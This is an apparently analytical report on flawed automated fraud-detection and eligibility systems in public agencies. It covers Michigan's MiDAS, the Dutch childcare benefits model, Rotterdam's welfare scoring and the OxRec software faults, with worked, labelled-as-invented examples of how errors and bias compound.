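Many findings were wrong because the software lacked documents that people had already supplied. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, described problems in moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe. In May 2014 CSG reported that source documents for converted cases were often no longer available. Some new documents were also missing because faxes went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read. In January 2015 a judge reversed a fraud finding against a man whose faxed form the agency had never processed.

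Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, left his job shortly before MiDAS started in 2013 and told the agency so. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, and in April 2014 its representative conceded at the hearing that he hadn't committed any. The agency neither confirmed nor denied a conversion problem, so the Free Press reconstructed it from judges' decisions and internal reports. The number of cases it affected is unknown.

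The missing records also led to wrong denials of benefits. In 2014, for example, a judge overturned a denial to Angelica Haney, a seasonal worker, because the agency had left out the two dependents on her claim. No count of false fraud findings includes mistakes like this.

Before switching on a new system, an agency can look for this kind of fault by drawing a few hundred old files at random, including faxed and scanned ones, and comparing each original record with what the new software displays. If documents are missing, the agency should not let the software treat an empty field as evidence against anyone.

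### What the 93% is a percentage of

The best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, came from the unemployment agency's own review, which the agency announced in December 2016, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 fraud findings reviewed were wrong. The agency had made many more findings than that, and it published further results in 2017. Michigan Advance and the complaint in the Cahoo case credit the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General, and the opening section of this report repeated the mistake.

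| Fraud findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, part of the review (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator, final review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

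*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final figures, and SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total of 43,928 reversals. Applying the 93% reversal rate to all 62,784 findings would have produced an estimate of about 58,000 reversals, a third too many. The agency could have drawn a random sample of 400 findings in the first months of operation, which would probably have put the rate within five points of the true 70%.

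The denominator also counts findings rather than people, and the 62,784 findings concerned 49,910 people. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but that number is close to 85% of 40,195, so it may be a count of findings. These rates cover only fraud findings and don't measure how often the agency paid or refused ordinary claims correctly.

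The agency said that in most reversals the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal often meant that the accusation was false and the overpayment was real. In other cases nobody could tell whether the finding was wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to quarterly averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed as proof. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. In another 15%, staff reversed the finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new.

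The 44% is the most useful number for agencies that plan to keep a person in the process. Investigators did better than the computer alone, but more than four in ten of their fraud findings still failed. One reason is probably that staff could apply the same decision rules as the software. Another is that it was not always clear whether a person or the software had decided. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, the agency's witness said that an examiner had made the findings, but the system's log showed automatic processing within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

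Appeals would have given a misleading estimate of the errors. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported on a February 2016 audit by the Auditor General, which found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the misrepresentation findings they heard and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. That was a strong warning, but people who appeal may have better cases than those who do not. Appeals also missed most of the errors, because people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period (4,955 cases). The review found 43,928 wrong findings among those that nobody had appealed. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

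The agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later prohibited findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches. Refunds and compensation took much longer.

### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan's food aid tool belongs to a different department from MiDAS and runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, and that the tool would allow the department to scan every case.

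The department says its tool differs from MiDAS in two ways. The tool only flags discrepancies for eligibility staff, who remain responsible for every decision. It also works before payment, when the department can correct an amount without demanding money back. Both differences are real, and a flag that leads to a telephone call does far less harm than an automatic fraud finding with a fourfold penalty.

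However, the investigators' record under MiDAS suggests that staff responsibility alone is not enough. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, asked how well the department had tested the tool. When Michigan Advance asked about safeguards, the department's spokesperson described protections for applicants' data, which do not affect accuracy.

Michigan is better placed to answer Gilman's question than it was in 2013. States already review random samples of food aid cases to calculate the federal payment error rate, and a separate federal measure covers refusals. The department could run the tool on cases that reviewers have rechecked, and publish how many errors the tool found, how many it missed and how many correct cases it flagged. The test should include refusals, because the new federal cost-sharing depends only on the payment error rate.

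### Britain's child benefit stoppages

In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also treated a missing record as evidence. It stopped child benefit, which normally ends when a family moves abroad, for about 23,500 families after Home Office travel data showed a parent leaving the country and no return. Some of these parents had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, which left no record of a return to the UK, and others had booked trips that they never took.

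Thousands of the families had never moved away. HMRC apologised, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee demanded an explanation. HMRC said that from then on it would give people time to reply before stopping their money.

HMRC could easily have measured this kind of error by checking 200 of the matched families, chosen at random. It also runs the payroll tax system, so it could have looked for current British wages and then contacted the families without any. If half had turned out to be living in the UK, the margin of error would have been seven percentage points either way, precise enough to show that the match could not justify stopping a payment.

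### Testing an agency's software from outside

People outside an agency cannot draw a sample of its files, but they can sometimes test its software with invented applicants. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) tested a Pennsylvania website this way after the state refused their request for the source code. The website told people whether they were likely to qualify for five benefits.

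They built 68,983 realistic test households, mostly from census survey data, and wrote a script that entered each one into the website and saved the answers. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science translated the eligibility rules from statutes and manuals into a separate program. They then compared the website's answers with the program's.

| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the coded law |
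|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |

The ranges reflect stricter and looser readings where the website did not ask for everything the law requires. For child care, the website turned away every household. For school meals, it made the opposite error, telling a family of five with an income of $828,500 that it qualified, although the limit was $55,815. For food assistance, it wrongly turned away at least 497 households, partly because it counted schoolchildren's wages, which the rules exclude. When the researchers removed a 16-year-old's $5,000 from one family's income, the website's answer changed to eligible.

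This method finds the faulty rule and estimates how many people it affects, which a few hand-made test cases cannot do. But the correct answers depended on one researcher's reading of the law. The website also gave advice, not official decisions, so nobody knows how many real families gave up because of it. Invented households have perfect records, so the method cannot detect lost faxes or late wages.

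### Using machine learning to find the agency's own mistakes

Most agencies use machine learning models to look for mistakes and fraud by claimants. Young and colleagues tested whether a model could find wrongly decided unemployment claims, including those where the agency had paid too little. They trained seven types of model, four of them deep learning models, on 80% of the audited claims and tested them on the other 20%. The best was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

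They also trained a second version of CatBoost that gave more weight to the rarer outcomes. The table applies their results to 10,000 claims with the error rates found in the audits, so 960 are overpaid and 760 underpaid.

| Error and model version | Claims flagged | Flagged correctly | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments, standard | 630 | 470 | 490 |
| Overpayments, reweighted | 2,290 | 780 | 180 |
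| Underpayments, standard | 190 | 130 | 630 |
| Underpayments, reweighted | 1,620 | 380 | 380 |

The standard version missed five in six underpayments. It was still useful for choosing files, since 69% of the claims it flagged were underpaid, compared with 7.6% of claims picked at random. The reweighted version found half of the underpayments, but about three in four of its flags were wrong. If the agency uses flags only to look for money it owes, a wrong flag takes some of an auditor's time but does not harm the claimant. An agency could therefore reasonably accept much lower precision than it would for a fraud check.

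These results probably overstate how well such a model would do in practice. The main test mixed all years together, so the model learned from claims decided in the same year as those it was tested on. An agency would have to predict next year's errors from earlier years, which Young and colleagues tested separately. They used only public data, though, and an agency with full case files might do better.

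Young and colleagues recommend the model as an aid to human auditors and suggest that it could replace random sampling for choosing which claims to audit. Replacing random sampling entirely would be a mistake. Auditors would find more errors per file, but the agency would no longer know its overall error rate and would lose the kind of data that made the model possible. An agency with time to review 1,000 files could draw 400 at random and let the model choose the other 600.

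## Testing what the model learns from past decisions

An agency that has no random sample of audited claims must train its model on its own past decisions. As the averaging example showed, the model then copies the mistakes in those decisions. A test on labels of the same kind won't reveal these mistakes, so the agency has to examine the labels themselves.

### Labels that record what an official did

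An agency wants to predict whether a claim is wrong, but its files show only whether an official decided it was wrong. The official may have misread a payslip, applied an unlawful rule or treated an unanswered letter as an admission.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a Latin American country's model for scoring children. The model estimated how close a child was to a specific administrative intervention, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. If the authorities had never noticed a child in danger, the training data would show that child as safe.

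The model's main performance figure, an area under the curve of 0.94, was also misleading. It means that a random child with the recorded outcome scored higher than a random child without it 94% of the time. Because the outcome was very rare, most of that success came from correctly ranking the great majority of children, who were never at risk. At the threshold in use, the model missed 27% of the children whom the authorities had separated from their families. Both figures measure agreement with past interventions, so neither shows how well the model finds children in danger.

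### Claims that nobody checked

An agency does not know whether an unchecked claim was right. If it counts every unchecked claim as correct in the training data, the people it checks most will look riskiest. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have 1,000 claims each, and 10% of the claims in each are wrong. Officials choose claims at random in both neighbourhoods but check twice as many in South, and they catch every error in the claims they check. The training data will then show about twice as many errors in South as in North.

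| Invented example | Claims checked | Errors found | Recorded error rate, all claims | Error rate, checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, first year | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| South, first year | 200 | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| North, second year | 0 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| South, second year | 300 | 30 | 3% | 10% |

A model trained on all the first-year claims would learn that South is twice as risky as North. If the agency then sends all 300 checks to South, it finds 30 errors there and none in North, which seems to confirm the model's prediction. This feedback loop can continue for years even if every calculation is correct.

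Training only on checked claims solves the problem here because officials chose which claims to check at random within each neighbourhood. If they had checked only the most suspicious claims in North and found 40 errors in 100, the model would have learned that North is four times as risky as South. A model trained only on checked claims also cannot learn about kinds of error that officials never look for. An agency can avoid both problems by checking some claims at random everywhere, as the French family benefit offices did to build their model.

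### Stand-ins for nationality and poverty

Deleting nationality or income from the data doesn't stop a model from using them, because other features can stand in for them. For example, language skills may indicate where a person was born, and rent may indicate income. The Latin American model used 40 variables describing mothers. Having information about the mother on file roughly doubled the probability of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father cut it to about a third.

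Written rules can have the same effect. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple rule-based profile that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023 to check for wrongly awarded grants. DUO scored more than 350,000 students with it. The profile contributed to indirect discrimination, meaning an apparently neutral criterion put one group at a particular disadvantage. In 2024 the education minister apologised to students with a non-European background.

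### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. The benefits department of the tax office pays this allowance in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. From April 2013 to November 2019, the department used a learned model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit an official should check. The state secretary for finance explained how the model worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

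Every month, before the department made payments, the model scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The department held back the highest-scoring applications for a manual check, and how many it held back depended on how many officials were available.

Staff built the model in 2013 from a list of possible risk indicators and from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Most of the early examples were applications that officials had checked by hand. The department later added applications that the model had selected, along with some chosen at random. The random cases should have weakened the feedback loop, but the letter does not include their number.

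One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because a Bulgarian gang had recently defrauded the benefits system, and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from people who weren't Dutch nationals. Not being a Dutch national raised an applicant's score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

The effect of this indicator shrank as the department added more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents, but this correction took five years. The department removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018.

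The amount parents paid towards childcare themselves was another strong indicator. Officials had found more mistakes among parents who paid little. The state covered up to 96% of costs for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so a small contribution usually meant a low income. The thousand highest-scoring childcare applications included disproportionate numbers of single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000.

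The state secretary said this was partly because people on low incomes receive the largest allowances, but could not rule out bias. The department had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but until late 2019 it had not properly examined whom the model selected.

A second possible feedback loop involved the tax office's monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes the list, drawing on PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021). Risk models sent any new signal about a listed person to a caseworker, and until 2019 the tax office also used the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

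### What the checking official knew

The officials who checked the selected applications did not know the score or the reason for the selection. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. Because they could not see the score, they could not simply defer to it, but they also could not tell parents why the model had chosen their files. The department also added the scores to cases that a separate screening team assessed. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), the ministry hired the consultancy PwC in October 2022 to investigate how widely staff had used them.

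If a parent did not send the documents, or the department failed to record them properly, an official checking the application could wrongly reduce the allowance. The department trained the model on the results of these checks, so a correct application with a missing document could be labelled incorrect in the training data. Parents with new applications sometimes waited several months for their first payment, while those already receiving the allowance had to wait for any increase they had requested.

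Enbergs and colleagues describe another label that staff misunderstood. The tax office ticked a box on some files to show that they needed further review. Staff at the debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took the tick to mean proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal repayment plan. A model trained on that box would have learned to predict fraud from cases nobody had yet assessed.

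### The rule that reclaimed the whole allowance

The worst financial harm came from the department's "all or nothing" approach. If parents made an error, such as paying only part of their own contribution, the department reduced the whole year's allowance to zero and demanded repayment.

For example, a parent might have annual childcare costs of €12,000, of which the state pays 90%, or €10,800. The parent should pay the other €1,200 but pays only €1,000. A proportionate rule would count costs of €11,800, reduce the allowance to €10,620 and reclaim €180. Under the department's approach, the parent would owe the full €10,800. If the department also judged that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and required 24 equal instalments, in this case of €450 a month. It could seize the cars of parents who did not pay and force them to sell their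 homes.

*Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020), the parliamentary committee's report, traces the problem to the original legislation. In 2004 the government's legal advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department paid so many benefits that it had to work like a machine. The administrative courts upheld the strict approach until October 2019. The committee concluded that this approach went beyond what the law required and blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

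Officials also had a financial incentive to find errors. In 2013 the department received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recover each year by reducing incorrect payments. A special fraud team stopped payments to all parents at childcare organisations it suspected, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually.

### How much harm came from the model

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after deciding to compensate the affected parents. Accounts of the model's role differ partly because the inquiries examined different parts of the scandal.

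The parliamentary committee described the model briefly, but its remit did not cover the use of nationality in risk profiles. The committee's emphasis on the strict rule is therefore not evidence that the model was harmless.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did investigate nationality, and concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The department could have used a more precise indicator relevant to a person's right to the allowance, such as whether the applicant had a valid residence permit or was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality. Because officials reviewed the selected files, the authority did not apply the European restrictions on fully automated decisions to the model.

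In 2017 the tax office told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits department corrected this in April 2019. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of personal data, including storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

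The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights measured the effect on people of foreign origin. Its full study, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, counted people with a foreign or second nationality and anyone who had moved to the Netherlands since 1989. The table shows how many times as often they experienced each measure as people of Dutch origin, according to the summary, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*

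| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the fraud team | 16.10 | Team disbanded |
| Selection by the learned model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection because of a high allowance | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Check before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The largest difference came from the fraud team. The ratio for all checks in 2014 was only 2, so most checks were probably routine ones made before the final award. The model's ratio was still 5.74 in 2018, when the citizenship indicator had little or no weight. Stand-ins for citizenship, such as low income, may explain part of this, and so may real differences in error rates. The Institute did not try to explain the differences because that was not necessary at this stage of a discrimination case.

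Its findings did shift the burden of proof in individual complaints, so the tax office now had to show that it had not discriminated. Parents had been unable to prove discrimination because the decisions they received did not explain why the department had selected them, and judges looked mainly at the written reasons for a decision. Parents could challenge a repayment demand in court without ever learning that a model had prompted the check.

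Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling, but it also describes the model as a small part of the scandal. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) also emphasises that the scandal involved the tax office's whole way of working.

The strict rule did great harm without the model. The department was already setting allowances to zero before 2013, and the fraud team's cases began with suspicions about childcare organisations. The model also ran before payment and was meant to prevent large debts. But the state secretary acknowledged that the checks often led to large repayments, because a small mistake could cost a parent the whole allowance.

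The model delayed payments and exposed some groups to far more checks, while the rule determined how much a parent lost if a check found a mistake. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have been discriminatory, but the parent in the example would have owed €180. Random selection would have distributed the checks more fairly, but the parent would still have owed €10,800. None of these four inquiries set out to count how many of the ruined families the model had selected, which would be needed to divide the harm precisely between the model and the rule.

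### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built it, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). *Rotterdam risk scores* describes the method as gradient-boosted decision trees, the same general approach as the best model in the American unemployment study. Lighthouse Reports found that the city trained the model on past records that included mental health history, relationships and languages spoken.

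From 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Feathers's figure of tens of thousands denied benefits is closer to the number of people the algorithm scored.

In 2021, government-backed outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city then paused the model. It later gave reporters the model, its training data and the user manuals, which Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used to reconstruct the scoring. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch affected a person's score. The two outlets concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Because language can stand in for ethnicity, the model could discriminate by ethnicity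 without the city recording it.

Outsiders could discover this only because they had the actual model and data. In a model made of many decision trees, no single weight shows how much language matters, because the effect of language depends on a person's other characteristics. A tester needs to change one answer in a file, keep the rest the same, compare the two scores, and repeat this for thousands of files. Rotterdam's officials had released some of the key information by accident, according to Feathers.

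The city could have tested the model before using it, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, and the discussion of outside audits covers its pilot.

### Predicting a different outcome

Sometimes the records are accurate but the agency has chosen the wrong thing to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that the algorithm the U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to select tax returns for audit has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported, so a small mistake can count as much as a large one. The IRS conducts most audits involving the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, cheaply by mail. It uses in-person audits more for people with higher incomes, and the number of examiners who conduct them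 fell by 25–40% between 2010 and 2019.

The invented figures below show how the choice of target affects whom the agency audits.

| Group | Returns with an error | Average unpaid tax per error | Expected unpaid tax per audit | Cost per audit | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid workers, audited by mail | 40% | $1,500 | $600 | $150 | $450 |
| High earners, audited in person | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $3,800 | $200 |

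A model that predicts whether a tax return contains an error will rank low-paid workers first for audit. If the agency uses the same records to predict the unpaid amount instead, high earners come first. If it then subtracts the cost of each audit, low-paid workers return to the top. All three targets are defensible, so the agency should choose among them openly rather than leave the choice to a programmer.

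Income differs between racial groups in the United States, so changing the target could also change how often the IRS audits each group. But *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* concerns income and does not show how large any racial effect would be. Relabelling can repair a model only if somebody recorded the better outcome. The IRS can predict unpaid amounts because auditors record them, but the Latin American authorities could not have relabelled their data because nobody had recorded which unnoticed children were in danger.

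### What a planner should ask for

The supplier or the agency's data team should document where each label came from: who or what made the decision, when, under which rule, with what evidence, and whether the person replied. The Dutch benefits department could not have done this. The data protection authority found no documentation of the model's training before March 2016. When the state secretary released more than seventy documents in 2021, there was no guarantee that they were complete, and parliament had to ask again which features had counted, how heavily and when. If an official rejected a claim because documents were missing, the label should record that reason rather than mark the claim as incorrect.

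The agency should then have reviewers decide a random sample of the labelled cases again. Suppose they review 200 claims from citizens and 200 from non-citizens, all labelled "incorrect". If they find that 10 of the citizens' claims and 60 of the non-citizens' claims were correct, then 5% of the citizens' labels and 30% of the non-citizens' labels are false. The margins of error are about three and six points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a model trained on these labels will overstate the risk of non-citizens' claims. Reviewers should also check a sample of claims labelled "correct", because officials may have missed errors in them.

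Once the model exists, the agency should compare its results for different groups, using randomly checked claims. Here each group has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong:

| Invented group | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of claims flagged | Precision | Share of correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch origin | 30 | 18 | 4.8% | 63% | 2% |
| Foreign origin | 60 | 180 | 24% | 25% | 20% |

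The audit of DUO's student grant profile compared groups by their probability of being classified as high-risk, which is the "share of claims flagged" column here. In that column, people of foreign origin are five times as likely to face a check. The last column gives a stronger reason to reject the model, because among people who did nothing wrong, those of foreign origin are ten times as likely to be checked. An agency that calculated only the overall precision would get 31% and miss this difference between groups.

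This comparison requires data on people's origins, which an agency may not be allowed to keep. The Dutch human rights institute counted people with a second nationality as being of foreign origin, but the data protection authority had fined the finance minister for storing that kind of information. An agency may therefore need an outside body to do the comparison. The institute published a framework for assessing risk profiles in January 2025 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

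Finally, the contract or policy should forbid training on the original outcomes of decisions that a court, a tribunal or the agency itself has overturned. If the correct answer is known, the agency should change the label and keep the case, because a correct claim that once looked suspicious is a useful example. If it is not known, the agency should leave the case out. It should then retrain the model, because correcting the data doesn't change the weights of a model already in use.

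This ban is not enough, because people appeal so few decisions. If Michigan's unemployment agency had trained a model before it reviewed its fraud findings, and had removed only those that judges had overturned, nearly all the false findings would have stayed in the training data. When judges find a rule unlawful, agencies should therefore exclude every decision made under it, including those that nobody challenged.

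The Dutch benefits department went further. When it began designing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse any of its old examples. Staff chose fixed indicators instead, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant does not know what to enter. Officials know why the system selected a file and tell the applicant. The department tried this on 500 housing benefit applications in a pilot it approved in September 2021. Old labels cannot distort fixed indicators, but the agency still has to compare their effects on different groups, as the student grant profile showed.

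## Calculating how errors add up along the chain

Even when a model is trained on carefully checked labels, its effect on people also depends on the old rule that comes before it and the busy official who comes after it. An agency can estimate the combined effect before buying the model by tracking correct and wrong payments separately through each stage.

### A rule with and without a model

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 payments a year, of which 5,000 are too high. Its data matching rule flags 4,000 of these overpayments, but also 9,500 of the 95,000 correct payments. Officials review every flagged case, recognise all the real overpayments, clear 60% of the false positives and wrongly cut the payment in the other 40%. Of the people whose payments are wrongly cut, 10% appeal, a slightly higher rate than in Michigan, and 70% of those who appeal win.

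With the rule alone, officials wrongly cut 3,800 payments. Of the people affected, 380 appeal and 266 win, which leaves 3,534 wrongful cuts. The agency then considers adding a learned model after the rule, so that officials see only the cases that both flag.

| Arrangement | Overpayments officials see | Correct payments officials see | False positives officials clear | Wrongful cuts | Wrongful cuts after appeals | Overpayments missed |
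|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 4,000 | 9,500 | 60% | 3,800 | 3,534 | 1,000 |
| Rule, then a good model | 3,000 | 2,850 | 60% | 1,140 | 1,060 | 2,000 |
| Rule, then a model that adds no information | 3,000 | 7,125 | 60% | 2,850 | 2,650 | 2,000 |
| Same uninformative model, but officials trust it | 3,000 | 7,125 | 20% | 5,700 | 5,301 | 2,000 |

The good model passes on 75% of the overpayments but only 30% of the correct payments. It prevents 2,660 wrongful cuts but misses 1,000 more overpayments. If the average overpayment is €300, that costs the agency €300,000 a year, less whatever it saves on checks and appeals.

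The uninformative model passes on 75% of both correct and mistaken flags, so it does no better than discarding a quarter of the flags at random. Wrongful cuts still fall by a quarter, which a supplier could present as a success. The agency can spot the problem by comparing precision, the share of flags that are real overpayments. Precision is about 30% for the rule alone and stays at 30% after the uninformative model, while the good model raises it to 51%.

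In the bottom row, officials clear only 20% of the false positives instead of 60% because they see that two systems agree. This leaves 5,700 wrongful cuts, 50% more than with no model. With the uninformative model, officials must clear at least 47% of the false positives to avoid making more wrongful cuts than with the rule alone. With the good model, they would make 2,850 wrongful cuts even if they cleared nobody, still fewer than with the rule alone. The section on human review covers how officials actually react to scores.

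### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

The number of wrongful cuts left after appeals is

N × (1 − b) × r × m × k × (1 − a × w)

Here N is the number of payments and b is the base rate. The rule flags a share r of the correct payments, the model passes on a share m of those, and officials wrongly cut a share k of the ones that reach them. A share a of the people affected appeal, and a share w of those who appeal win. For the rule alone, m is 1 and the formula gives 100,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.93 = 3,534.

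Each stage's error rate must be measured on the cases that reach that stage. Suppose a supplier tests a model on all payments and reports that it flags 10% of the correct ones. If the agency uses 10% for m, it will expect the model to pass on 950 of the rule's 9,500 false positives, leading to 380 wrongful cuts. These figures are right only if the rule and the model make their mistakes independently, meaning that the model is no more likely to flag a correct payment the rule has flagged than any other correct payment.

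A model that also reads the tax record will probably repeat many of the rule's mistakes, because a late wage like Dana's looks like undeclared income in that record. If the model also flags 90% of the rule's false positives, officials will make 3,420 wrongful cuts, nine times the expected number.

The same problem affects the assumption that officials clear 60% of false positives. The 5,700 they clear without the model may be the easy ones, with a payslip already in the file. The good model removes 6,650 false positives. If it removes all the easy ones first, officials get every remaining case wrong, and the number of wrongful cuts is 2,850 instead of 1,140. If it removes the hard ones first, the number could fall to zero. A pilot in which officials decide a few hundred cases that the model has passed on would show which is closer to the truth.

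The number of cases checked matters as much as accuracy. Suppose the agency has staff to check only 2,000 of the rule's 13,500 flags, chosen at random, and they make about 560 wrongful cuts. If the agency hires enough staff to check all 5,850 cases the good model passes on because of that model, wrongful cuts roughly double to 1,140, even though each check is less likely to end in a wrongful cut. Michigan's food aid department cited the ability to scan every case as a reason for its tool.

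An agency can also place the model beside the rule, so that either one can trigger a check. The French family benefit offices use their model and their record comparisons in roughly this way. This arrangement can only add to the false positives that officials see, whereas a model placed after the rule can only reduce them. If the invented agency's model flagged 5% of the 85,500 correct payments that the rule did not flag, officials would see 4,275 more false positives and make 1,710 more wrongful cuts.

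### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Errors that overlap differently in different groups can make a chain unfair even if each part passes a fairness test. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 correct payments:

| Group | Rule flags | Model flags | Both flag | At least one flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 100 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| Uneven wages | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

The rule and the model each flag 10% of the correct payments in each group. But among people with uneven wages, both react to the same odd months, so they mostly flag the same people. If the agency checks only cases that both flag, people with uneven wages are eight times as likely to be checked as people with steady wages. If it checks cases that either one flags, people with steady wages are more likely to be checked, at 19% against 12%.

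One counterexample is enough to show that fair parts do not guarantee a fair combination. Computer scientists call this a problem of composition. Two biased parts can also offset each other. An agency therefore can't rely on separate fairness certificates for its rule and its model. It has to count who is checked, and who loses money, at the end of the chain.

Accuracy has the same limitation. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, argues that good predictions do not automatically lead to better results for society. According to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the bureau wants evaluators to judge the algorithm, the human decisions and the interventions together.

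### OxRec: a published formula in faulty software

All these calculations assume that the agency's software runs the model its developers tested. For about seven years, the Dutch probation service used software that did not match the tested model.

The service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. Its officers use OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. An officer answers 13 questions, including ones about age, past violence, income and drug use. Like the French model, the software turns the weighted answers into a probability. For any kind of reoffending within two years, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool)* classes a probability below 30% as low, 30% to 49% as medium, and 50% or more as high. The officer then makes the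 final judgement, and the suspect, prosecutor and judge receive the result in an appendix to the report.

Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted the weights to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a method from the 1970s that, like the French model, is a borderline case of machine learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues explain in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026) that people chose the variables and the structure, and the algorithm found only the weights.

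The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the service's source code in 2025. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), it reported three faults that had been there since the service introduced the tool in 2018:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. It therefore scored prisoners too low and everyone else too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, these people received the prisoners' formula after all, so the two faults cancelled out.
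- For general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

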